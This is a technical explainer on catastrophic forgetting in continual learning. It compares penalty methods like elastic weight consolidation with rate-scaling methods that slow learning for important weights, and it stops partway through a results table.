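# Lowering the learning rate of important weights to prevent forgetting in continual learning

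## How networks forget, and what a per-parameter learning rate is

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, or on a stream of data that changes over time, with little or no access to the earlier data. When a neural network trains on something new, its performance on older tasks usually drops sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to avoid the problem by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all their data. This is expensive for a large model. One cheaper defence gives each weight its own learning rate and lowers that rate for weights that earlier tasks depend on.

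### Why a second task overwrites the first

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the data at hand, and it repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one weight w, the gradient descent update is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the gradient, the slope of the loss L as the weight w changes, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far w moves for a given slope. The gradient usually comes from a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

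The loss in this formula covers only the current data, and that is enough to produce forgetting. Take a single weight and two tasks whose losses are parabolas:

L₁(w) = ½c₁(w − u₁)²

L₂(w) = ½c₂(w − u₂)²

The loss on task 1 is lowest at w = u₁ and the loss on task 2 at w = u₂, while c₁ and c₂ set how steeply each loss rises on either side. After training on task 1 the weight sits at u₁. Training then switches to task 2, whose gradient is c₂(w − u₂), and n steps later the weight stands at

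w = u₂ + (1 − ηc₂)ⁿ(u₁ − u₂)

With η = 0.1 and c₂ = 1, the weight covers about 65% of the distance to u₂ after 10 steps and more than 99% after 50. By then, the loss on task 1 has risen from zero to nearly ½c₁(u₂ − u₁)². This increase is proportional to the steepness c₁, but the weight's movement doesn't depend on c₁ at all, so a weight that matters a great deal to task 1 moves exactly as far as one that hardly matters to it.

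When a network learns a new task, the many small changes to its weights do not mostly cancel in their effect on an old task, although Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reasonably suggested in 1986 that they might. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and even a little of the new training caused drastic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget so much less.

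*Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of forgetting. They trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then for 50 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. MNIST accuracy reached 97% in the first 50 epochs. During training on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on the clothing images rose to 85%, while MNIST accuracy fell to about 20% within 25 epochs. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

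Networks that forget usually have enough capacity for all their tasks. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, point out that a network that forgets earlier digits when it learns them two at a time can classify all ten when it trains on them mixed together. Weights that work for every task therefore exist, but gradient descent on the newest task's loss alone does not find them. Training longer on each task can even increase forgetting, as the formula above suggests. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a network with no protection against forgetting on 20 tasks, each with MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. Between learning each task and the end of the sequence, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 8 percentage points with one pass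 through each task's data and 40 points with five passes.

### One rate for all weights, or one for each

Lowering η does not solve this. In the one-weight example, a smaller η slows the forgetting of task 1 and the learning of task 2 by the same factor. Plasticity is how readily a weight or a whole network changes in response to new data, and stability is its resistance to such change. A network that learns continually needs some of both, but more of one tends to mean less of the other. This conflict is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. A single learning rate sets the same balance for every weight.

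A per-parameter learning rate strikes it weight by weight. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, write it as a vector of step sizes α with one entry for each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

The learning rate is also called the step size, a term some researchers prefer because a large step does not always mean fast learning. In one small example, a linear model has two weights. The correct value of w₁ is always 0, while the correct value of w₂ flips at random between −1 and 1. Among all fixed pairs of step sizes, the average error was lowest with α₁ = 0 for w₁ and α₂ ≈ 0.33 for w₂. A single step size η shared by both weights cannot hold w₁ still while letting w₂ change.

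Rate scaling applies this idea to the protection of old tasks. It estimates how much earlier tasks depend on each weight, and multiplies the weight's update by a factor that falls as this importance rises. It leaves the loss unchanged. Penalty methods, the main alternative, add a term to the loss that penalizes moving important weights away from their stored values. Rate scaling has a biological counterpart in metaplasticity, in which a synapse's history alters its capacity for later change. Reviewers classify rate scaling differently. Qu, Rahmani and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances of Continual Learning in Computer Vision*, put it under regularization with the penalty methods, whereas van de Ven and colleagues group it with methods that change how training minimizes the loss but not the loss itself.

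### Adam has per-parameter rates too

Many networks already train with a separate rate for each weight, because they train with Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). For every weight Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g, and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ gives each weight its own effective rate, which is meant to make training efficient. Steps stay roughly within α whether a weight's gradients are large or small, so the same α can suit both kinds of weight.

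Adam works a little like rate scaling, but several thousand updates into task 2, its rates reflect almost only task 2. Adam gives a weight a smaller effective rate when v̂, the running average of that weight's squared gradients, is larger. Kingma and Ba note that v̂ approximates the diagonal Fisher information (for each weight, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability), which is also a common estimate of importance. However, they want gradients from the distant past to count for little. At the default β₂ = 0.999, a squared gradient keeps 37% of its original contribution to the average after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000.

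Normalizing by recent gradients also doesn't reliably pick out the weights worth keeping. Degris and colleagues ran a larger version of their test, with 15 weights whose correct value stays at zero and 5 whose correct values flip between −1 and 1. Adam gave all 20 the same step size, because the inputs all had the same variance and every weight shared the same error. It did slightly worse than plain SGD and much worse than SGD with ideal per-weight step sizes. IDBD, an algorithm Richard Sutton published in 1992 that tunes each step size by gradient descent on the loss, matched the ideal. These are linear problems that reward tracking a moving target, so the results are better evidence of the limits of Adam's heuristic than of how to protect old tasks in a deep network. IDBD was also sensitive to the scale of the target weights, and changing that scale shifted its best setting by five orders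 of magnitude.

The choice of optimizer also affects how much a network forgets. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, found that networks trained with plain SGD often forget less than those trained with Adam. Recent results on Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes and normalizes each update, are mixed. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) found that plain low-rank fine-tuning with Muon, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model, matched or beat two methods designed to prevent forgetting. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reported that Muon-based fine-tuning of two small language models caused 1.6 and 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Part of that gap may come from switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning, which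 is known to erode what a model has learned. These results don't establish a general ranking of optimizers. But if a protective method beats a baseline trained with a different optimizer, that is weak evidence for the method, because the optimizer may explain the difference.

### Settings and benchmarks

The difficulty of continual learning depends heavily on what the network has to work out at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, can illustrate all of them. In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity along with the image, so it only has to choose between two digits, such as 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the network does not receive the task's identity, but the possible answers are the same for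 every task, for instance "even" or "odd". In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all ten digits, including pairs such as 1 and 2 that never appeared together in training. Some papers call the task-incremental case "multi-head" evaluation, because each task has a separate output layer, and the class-incremental case "single-head".

Any of the three settings can occur with or without task boundaries, which are signals that one task has ended and another begins. Task-free learning has no such signal, and the data may drift gradually from one task to the next. Boundaries matter because many protective methods update their stored information when a task ends, for example by saving a copy of the weights.

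Three benchmarks recur in this literature:

- Permuted MNIST makes each new task by shuffling the pixels of every digit image in one fixed way. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias note that researchers now use it less, as too artificial.
- Split CIFAR-100 divides a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes into successive groups, such as 10 tasks of 10 classes or 20 tasks of 5.
- CORe50, which Lomonaco and Maltoni introduced in *CORe50* (2017) with robot vision in mind, has 164,866 images of 50 household objects, filmed in 11 sessions with changing light, background and pose, according to *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (2020).

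Van de Ven and colleagues measured the room for improvement in each setting by training the same network twice, once on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting and once on all the data together. The figures are final accuracies averaged over tasks.

| Setting | Split MNIST, in sequence | Split MNIST, together | Split CIFAR-100, in sequence | Split CIFAR-100, together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
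| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

A method can therefore look strong in the task-incremental setting while improving fairly little on the unprotected network. In the class-incremental setting on Split MNIST, the unprotected network scores about as well as it would if it could recognize only the last two digits it was trained on.

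### Measuring what a network keeps

Let a(k, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to k, and let T be the number of tasks. The definitions of average accuracy and backward transfer below come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. The forgetting and intransigence measures come from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* by Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018).

| Measure | Definition |
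| --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | mean of a(T, j) over all tasks |
| Backward transfer | mean of a(T, j) − a(j, j) over tasks before the last |
| Forgetting | mean, over tasks before the last, of the best earlier accuracy on task j minus a(T, j) |
| Intransigence | a*(T) − a(T, T), where a*(T) is the accuracy on task T of a reference model trained on all the tasks together |

In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST example, average accuracy is about 52%, backward transfer is −77 percentage points and forgetting is 77 points, so the network lost most of its accuracy on MNIST. If a jointly trained network scored 88% on Fashion-MNIST (an invented figure), intransigence would be 3 points, meaning the network learned the new task nearly as well as it could have.

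Average accuracy is a poor guide on its own. A network that forgets the first task and learns the second, scoring 0% and 100%, has the same average as one that remembers the first but learns nothing of the second. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore measure forgetting together with intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks. Strongly protecting important weights usually reduces forgetting but increases intransigence.

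Backward transfer and forgetting can also differ in magnitude. Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 just after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three tasks. Backward transfer for task 1 is the final accuracy minus the accuracy just after learning it, or 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Forgetting is the best earlier accuracy minus the final accuracy, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which includes the loss of the improvement gained during task 2.

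All four measures are based on accuracy, which can be low even when the weights still hold knowledge of a task. Ashley and colleagues therefore also measured relearning, which is how much faster a network masters a task the second time. On MNIST, the optimizer RMSProp (roughly Adam without momentum) kept by far the most accuracy on the old task, but SGD did best on relearning. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on the old task fell below 0.1% with all four optimizers they tried, but the optimizers still differed in relearning.

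## The case for protecting weights with a penalty in the loss

Supporters of penalty methods argue that networks forget because training minimizes the wrong loss. A network that learns tasks in sequence should end with a low total loss over all its tasks, L₁ + L₂ + …, but training on the newest task minimizes only that task's term. On this view, gradient descent itself works correctly, and the remedy is to add approximations of the missing terms to the loss. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, call such an approximation a surrogate loss, a simple stored function that replaces a task's real loss once its data is unavailable.

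Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known surrogate, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They reason that because many settings of a large network's weights solve a task equally well, a good solution to task 2 probably lies close to the network's solution to task 1, and a penalty on distance can steer training towards it. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more.

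### From Bayes' rule to a quadratic penalty

EWC treats the weights θ as uncertain quantities. A prior distribution gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights before any data arrives, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the plausibility given the data. For two tasks with data D₁ and D₂, the rule gives

log p(θ | D₁, D₂) = log p(D₂ | θ) + log p(θ | D₁) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task 2. The second is the posterior from task 1, which acts as the prior for task 2. It contains all the information in D₁ about the weights, so a learner that could store it exactly would not need the old data.

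No one can compute this posterior exactly for a deep network. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out how EWC approximates it:

1. Training on task 1 ends at θ*, a minimum of −log p(θ | D₁). The slope there is zero, so close to θ* the function is roughly a constant plus ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, known as the Laplace approximation.
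2. If the network predicts task 1 almost perfectly, H is close to N₁F, where N₁ is the number of training examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. F needs only first derivatives. (The original prior adds a further term, which EWC ignores.)
3. For a million weights, F would have a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ per weight.
4. A tunable strength λ replaces N₁, because with limited data the Gaussian tends to be too narrow.

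Maximizing the approximate posterior then means minimizing

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the anchor for weight i. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the network fits task 1 well and that the weights stay near θ* afterwards. Using only the diagonal also ignores how weights act together. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a rank-one matrix, which does link different weights.

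### A compromise between tasks

In the one-weight example from the previous section (optima u₁ and u₂, steepnesses c₁ and c₂), the weight now settles where the slope of the penalty cancels the slope of the loss on task 2:

w = (c₂u₂ + λF·u₁) / (c₂ + λF)

With u₁ = 0, u₂ = 1 and c₂ = 1, an important weight with λF = 4 stops at 0.2, and an unimportant one with λF = 0.25 stops at 0.8. If λF equals c₁, the weight ends exactly where training on both tasks together would have put it. Once the weight has settled, further training on task 2 doesn't move it.

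The penalty can also pull back a weight that a noisy batch has displaced, because its slope, λF(w − θ*), grows with distance from the anchor θ*. This works even when that weight does not affect the task 2 loss. Rate scaling cannot do this, because it only multiplies the new task's gradient, which stays zero if it is already zero. However, very stiff penalties can make training numerically unstable.

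### What the penalty has to store

For each weight, EWC stores the current value, the anchor and the importance. Rate scaling does not need the anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a new penalty with its own anchor after each task, so storage grew with the number of tasks.

Huszár showed that these extra penalties also count old data twice. Training on task 2 already included a penalty that pulled the weights towards the task 1 solution, so a penalty centred on the new solution reflects both tasks. Adding the old penalty to it favours the earliest tasks. The consistent version keeps one penalty, centred on the latest weights, and sums the Fisher values of all tasks so far.

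Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned this into online EWC, which also lets old importance fade:

F̄ₖ = γF̄ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ, with γ < 1

While training on task k, the penalty uses γF̄ₖ₋₁ as the importance of the weights. The method also rescales each task's Fisher values to a common size, because otherwise tasks on which the network acts more decisively would get more protection.

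Online EWC and the original EWC were both tested on 50 alphabets of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, with each alphabet as a task. The reported parameter counts were 217,000 for the unprotected network, 446,000 for online EWC and 11.1 million for the original EWC. After one pass through the alphabets, average accuracy was 70.0% with online EWC, 67.3% with the original and 26.2% with no protection. Results varied by three to five points with the order of the tasks, so the two versions performed about equally well. However, online EWC discards the oldest anchors, and in a small network trained on Permuted MNIST it retained the first task less well than the original.

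Fading the importance of earlier tasks lets weights keep moving to fit new ones. If every task in the one-weight example is equally steep and λ = 1, then without fading, the penalty before task t is t − 1 times as steep as the new loss, and the weight moves only 1/t of the way towards the new optimum. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar power-law decline for networks of fixed size under EWC. With fading, the fraction of the distance that the weight moves levels off at 1 − γ, or 5% for γ = 0.95. But when Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on a sequence of Atari video games, on a new game both versions of EWC reached only about half the score of a separately trained network.

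### Three ways to estimate importance

EWC, synaptic intelligence (SI) and memory aware synapses (MAS) all use a quadratic penalty and differ mainly in how they estimate each weight's importance. Rate-scaling methods reuse the same estimates.

EWC uses the diagonal Fisher information. For a classifier, it is

Fᵢ = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The sum runs over all possible labels y, with each term weighted by the probability the network assigns to that label. Fᵢ is large when a small change in weight i would noticeably change the network's predictions.

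SI, the method of Zenke and colleagues, instead credits each weight with its share of the progress during training. A step that changes weight i by δᵢ changes the loss by about gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient. Adding these contributions along the whole path of training, and dividing by the square of the net distance Δᵢ that the weight moved, gives

ωᵢ = −Σ gᵢδᵢ over all steps

Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

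The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. The division turns a drop in loss into a measure of steepness, and SI adds up Ωᵢ over tasks. In the one-weight example, a weight that starts a distance d from u₁ lowers the loss by ½c₁d² when it moves to u₁, so Ω is ½c₁ if ξ is negligible. SI's penalty at strength 1, Ω(w − u₁)², then equals the loss on task 1.

MAS, from Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measures how sensitive the network's output f(x) is to each weight:

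Ωᵢ = average over inputs x of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ|

Here ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared outputs. Using this single number requires one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) per example, instead of one for each output. In two of the paper's tests, this shortcut made no difference to forgetting.

| Estimate | When to compute it | Extra computation | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
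| Diagonal Fisher | after each task | one backward pass per example and class, if exact | not needed for the exact version |
| SI path integral | during training | almost none, since training already produces gᵢ and δᵢ | needed, as part of ordinary training |
| MAS sensitivity | after training, on any inputs | one backward pass per example | not needed |

SI suits pretrained networks poorly because it needs the whole training path. Aljundi and colleagues note that a pretrained weight may be useful without moving much, in which case SI underestimates its importance. MAS can compute importance from data the network receives after deployment. In one test, the researchers trained a network on eight image datasets in turn, starting with flowers, but computed importance from a single species of flower. Accuracy on that species fell by 2%, compared with 8% for the flower dataset as a whole. Accuracy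 on the last task rose from 69% to 84% because more of the network was free to change.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tried EWC on Permuted MNIST. A network trained with plain SGD forgot the first task. An equally strong penalty on every weight preserved much of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. They then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1, which represented human-level play. With ordinary training, the total score stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several games, though they did not match ten separate networks. These agents also had a separate short-term memory of recent play for each game and a few game-specific parameters, so their results did not depend on the penalty alone.

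Zenke and colleagues tested SI on Split MNIST. By the end of the five tasks, an unprotected network's accuracy on the first two had fallen to chance, while a network trained with SI lost little accuracy. On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, SI performed about as well as EWC. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, followed by five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. SI was more accurate than the unprotected network on every task except the last.

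Split MNIST and the CIFAR sequence were both task-incremental, and penalties do much worse in the class-incremental setting. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) divided CIFAR-100 into ten class-incremental tasks. Final accuracy was 9.9% with SI, 10.6% with EWC, 17.5% with online EWC and 23.4% with MAS.

### How far to trust the estimates

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher estimate by adding random noise to the weights of a trained Atari agent. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimate does carry information about importance. However, noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, based on the Fisher estimate, did as much harm as the concentrated noise. EWC therefore leaves some weights free to change even though they matter for the old task.

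Results also depend on how the programmer computes the Fisher, which papers seldom report. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five versions. The exact version sums over all labels. A faster one draws a single label from the network's predictions for each example. The empirical Fisher uses only the true label. The batched version, probably the most common because two popular software libraries use it, adds up the gradients of a batch before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. For example, two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 have an average squared gradient of 1, but the square of their summed gradient is 0.

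The table gives average final accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 (five tasks of two classes, task-incremental), with the best λ for each version.

| Version | Accuracy | Total training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label per example | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched, 128 examples | 83.4% | 667 s |
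| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

Van de Ven recommends the exact version of the Fisher, computed on fewer examples if time is short. The gain of about 14 points over no protection is clear, but the ranking among versions is tentative because the accuracies have standard errors of about 0.7 points. More important in practice, the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between versions, so a researcher who copies λ from a paper that computed the Fisher differently may get a penalty that is far too weak or too strong.

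Part of this difference comes from how each version treats examples that the network already classifies confidently. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Its raw output contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the exact Fisher but 0.01² = 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher, about a hundred times less. After thorough training, the network may classify most examples this confidently. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a Fisher computed after training had converged gave a penalty about one ten-thousandth the size of the ordinary loss. The remedy was to compute the Fisher at epoch 10, before convergence.

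A larger λ can correct a Fisher that is uniformly too small, but not one that gives some examples too much influence. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) demonstrated the second problem with a small two-class network trained on data in which 5% of the labels were wrong. The mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher, because the network fitted them badly and their gradients were large. When Wiest divided each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the network's output, the mislabelled examples' share fell to 5%.

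This correction also helped on ImageNet-R, a realistic benchmark of artworks and other renditions of everyday objects, where it raised final accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). It made no clear difference on a sequence of language tasks. Wiest also derives the penalty without Bayes' rule, by requiring that the loss on each old example stay the same. To a first approximation, this requirement yields EWC with the empirical Fisher. This derivation justifies the penalty even if the Fisher isn't an accurate measure of curvature, though someone still has to choose what the penalty should preserve.

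Liu and Chang propose a different repair, which is to reverse the sign of the network's raw outputs while computing the Fisher so that confident correct predictions produce large gradients. In their ten-task CIFAR-100 test, this raised final accuracy from EWC's 10.6% to 29.4%. The EWC baseline may have been unusually weak, because they built their experiments on one of the libraries that van de Ven criticizes for using the batched Fisher. In Wiest's comparison, the same repair did slightly worse than EWC on ImageNet-R (56.9% against 59.8%) but much better on a task of labelling every pixel in an image. Liu and Chang also find that MAS can give high importance to weights that contribute to a large negative output, even though that output hardly affects the prediction.

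Despite their different origins, the three estimates may measure nearly the same thing. Benzing (2020) argues in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher. SI does so because its calculation is biased. It multiplies a weight's gradient by its update, and both come from the same batch. If the true gradient is g and the batch adds noise σ, then under plain SGD the product is proportional to (g + σ)², which on average exceeds the intended value by σ². The noise is usually much larger than the gradient, so SI mostly adds up squared noise, which is closely related to the Fisher.

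Benzing tested this by splitting SI's estimate into its two parts. On a Split CIFAR benchmark, standard SI reached 74.4%, a version without the bias 72.5%, and a version with only the bias 75.1%. If this explanation is right, SI should also do worse when large batches average out the noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI fell to 70.0%, while a method that estimates the square root of the Fisher directly stayed at 74.4%. On the same benchmark, MAS, the Fisher and its square root all scored between 73.1% and 73.7%.

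Erratic data can still make importance estimates unreliable. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which studies emotion recognition from brain recordings, attributes this problem in both EWC and SI to noisy gradients and the variability of each person's signals.

These estimates all use squared gradients, so a copy of v̂, Adam's running average of squared gradients, can replace them if it is saved at the end of a task. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) rescaled such an average and used it in place of the Fisher in EWC. Both the average and the ordinary Fisher worked significantly better than a penalty of equal strength on all weights.

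## The case for shrinking the learning rate of important weights

Supporters of rate scaling accept the importance estimates that penalty methods use, but they object to adding anything to the loss. In their view, the new task's loss is a perfectly good guide to learning that task. Networks forget because training lets every weight follow it equally freely, including the weights that earlier tasks depend on. The remedy is to leave the loss alone and restrict how far important weights can move:

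θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · g(Ωᵢ) · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here L is the loss on the current data only, Ωᵢ is the importance of weight i, and the function g equals 1 at zero importance and falls towards 0 as importance rises. If g is 0.1 for a weight, each step that weight takes is a tenth of the normal size.

With a penalty, the new task's gradient pushes an important weight away from its old value and the penalty pulls it back. Özgün, Rickmann and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Driven Continual Learning for Segmentation Across Domains*, call a lower learning rate "a more direct means to avoid changes to important parameters". A lower rate also leaves the new task's minimum where it was. In the one-weight example, a penalty brings the weight to rest between u₁ and u₂. With rate scaling, u₂ remains the only resting point and g sets how quickly the weight approaches it. Supporters count this as an advantage, but it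 also means that a weight with g above zero keeps moving as long as the new task's gradient pushes it.

Rate scaling also has the practical advantage of avoiding both the anchors and the instability of stiff penalties. Some versions update importance at every step, so they don't need task boundaries.

### From importance to rate

The simplest g is a straight line. Lomonaco, Maltoni and Pellegrini (2019), in *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches*, use one in AR1*, a method they designed with robot vision in mind:

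g = 1 − F/max_F

F is the weight's importance according to SI, and max_F is a ceiling that the programmer chooses. Any importance above the ceiling counts as max_F, so the most important weights stop changing. Özgün and colleagues use the same linear rule in MAS-LR, g = 1 − Ω, where Ω is the importance from MAS, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

SynGAP (synaptic geometric adaptive preconditioning), a method from August 2026, replaces the line with a smooth curve based on the tanh function. It measures importance by the Fisher information, relative to the average F̄ over the whole network, and a small constant keeps every weight slightly plastic. Without that constant, 1 − tanh(F/F̄) is a simplified version of the curve. Leon (2026), in *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning*, uses

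g = 1 / (1 + κΩ)

where κ sets the strength of protection. This factor never reaches zero.

The table compares the three shapes. An importance of 1 corresponds to max_F in AR1*, the top of the range in MAS-LR, the network average in the tanh curve, and 1/κ in Leon's rule.

| Importance | Linear, with ceiling | 1 − tanh | 1/(1 + κΩ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
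| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.09 |

The curves differ most for very important weights. Without the ceiling, the straight line would turn negative above 1, and the weight would move in the direction that raises the new task's loss.

The scale can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose nine weights have an importance of 1 and a tenth has 91, so the average is 10. A linear rule with its ceiling at 91 freezes the tenth weight and leaves the others at 99% of their normal rate, which hardly protects them. Lowering the ceiling to 2 reduces their rate to 50% of normal. The tanh curve, scaled by the average, leaves them at 90%.

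Real importance values are similarly lopsided. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018), which introduced AR1*'s predecessor AR1, plotted the Fisher values of an image classifier trained on CORe50 with EWC, and few weights had high values. With a ceiling of 0.001, only about one weight in a thousand had reached it after three batches of data. With SI, about a tenth as many had. AR1* uses SI with the same ceiling, so it probably freezes very few weights completely, at least early on.

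With Adam, the factor has to multiply the finished step rather than the gradient. Adam normalizes each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a constant g that multiplies the gradient cancels out, and the weight moves as fast as before. *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) describes weight velocity attenuation, a simplified alternative to EWC that reduces the optimizer's proposed step for each weight in proportion to the weight's accumulated importance.

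### The same accuracy without the anchors

Lomonaco and colleagues adopted rate scaling because of two practical problems with penalties. One is that the penalty strength λ needs careful tuning. At each step, the penalty moves a weight back towards its anchor by a fraction ηλF of the distance to it. If this fraction exceeds 1, the weight overshoots. If the fraction is 1.5, a weight that starts a distance of 1 from its anchor lands 0.5 away on the other side, and it still converges over later steps. If it is 2.5, the weight lands 1.5 away, then 2.25, and training diverges.

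A few weights have far higher Fisher values than the rest, and they limit how large λ can be for the whole network. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* therefore caps the Fisher values in the penalty at max_F and keeps λ below 1/(η · max_F). In the EWC runs of Lomonaco and colleagues, with η = 0.0001 and max_F = 0.001, this limit was 10 million, and they used 2 million. Scaling the learning rate does not pull weights toward an anchor, so it cannot overshoot one. However, it still needs a scale for importance, and in AR1* the choice of max_F determines how strongly weights are protected.

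The other problem is that anchors take up memory. To see whether AR1* could do without them, Lomonaco and colleagues compared its rate-scaling rule with the penalty it replaced. They used NICv2, a version of CORe50 that splits the images into many small batches, some with new objects and others with new views of familiar ones. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the 79-batch version, accuracy was effectively the same, with rate scaling ahead by less than 0.1% on average, but the network no longer had to store about 3.2 million anchors. AR1* needed 12.2 MB of extra memory, compared with 24.4 MB for EWC.

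This is a fairly clean comparison, because the rest of the method stayed the same. AR1*'s much larger lead over EWC is weaker evidence about the effect of rate scaling, because AR1* also trains its output layer with CWR*, which EWC did not have. CWR* learns temporary output weights on each batch and then merges them into a permanent set. When training used 391 smaller batches, each with about 300 video frames of a single object, EWC failed to learn effectively, while AR1* kept improving.

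CWR* on its own is a more informative baseline. It freezes every layer below the output after the first batch, whereas AR1* lets those layers keep learning at reduced rates. AR1* was more accurate with 79 batches, but its advantage shrank as the batches got smaller and vanished with 391. Lomonaco and colleagues suspect that training steps based on so few, nearly identical images cause overfitting. Depending on batch size, AR1* finished with 55% to 65% accuracy, while training on all the data together gave about 85%.

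### One rate for each weight, filter or neuron

Özgün and colleagues also compared rate scaling with a penalty, and found a larger difference. Their network labelled brain structures in MRI scans. It learned first from 13 scans in one dataset, then from three more scans, one at a time. These three differed from the first set in the patient's age, the scanner's magnet strength or the presence of disease. The network never saw earlier scans again, because hospitals often cannot share old scans for privacy reasons.

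All the protective methods used MAS importance. The raw values were so skewed that training became unstable, so the researchers capped the outliers before rescaling. MAS-LR lowered the learning rates of important weights. A variant, MAS-Fix, froze up to 25% of the network after the first domain and up to another 25% after each later one.

The Dice score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the predicted regions overlap with the hand-drawn ones. The overall score below is the average Dice score over all domains, with each domain tested just after the network learned it and at every later stage. The remembering score is 1 minus the average drop in Dice on earlier domains.

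| Method | Overall Dice | Remembering | Dice on each new domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.716 | 0.903 | 0.770 |
| MAS penalty | 0.742 | 0.929 | 0.783 |
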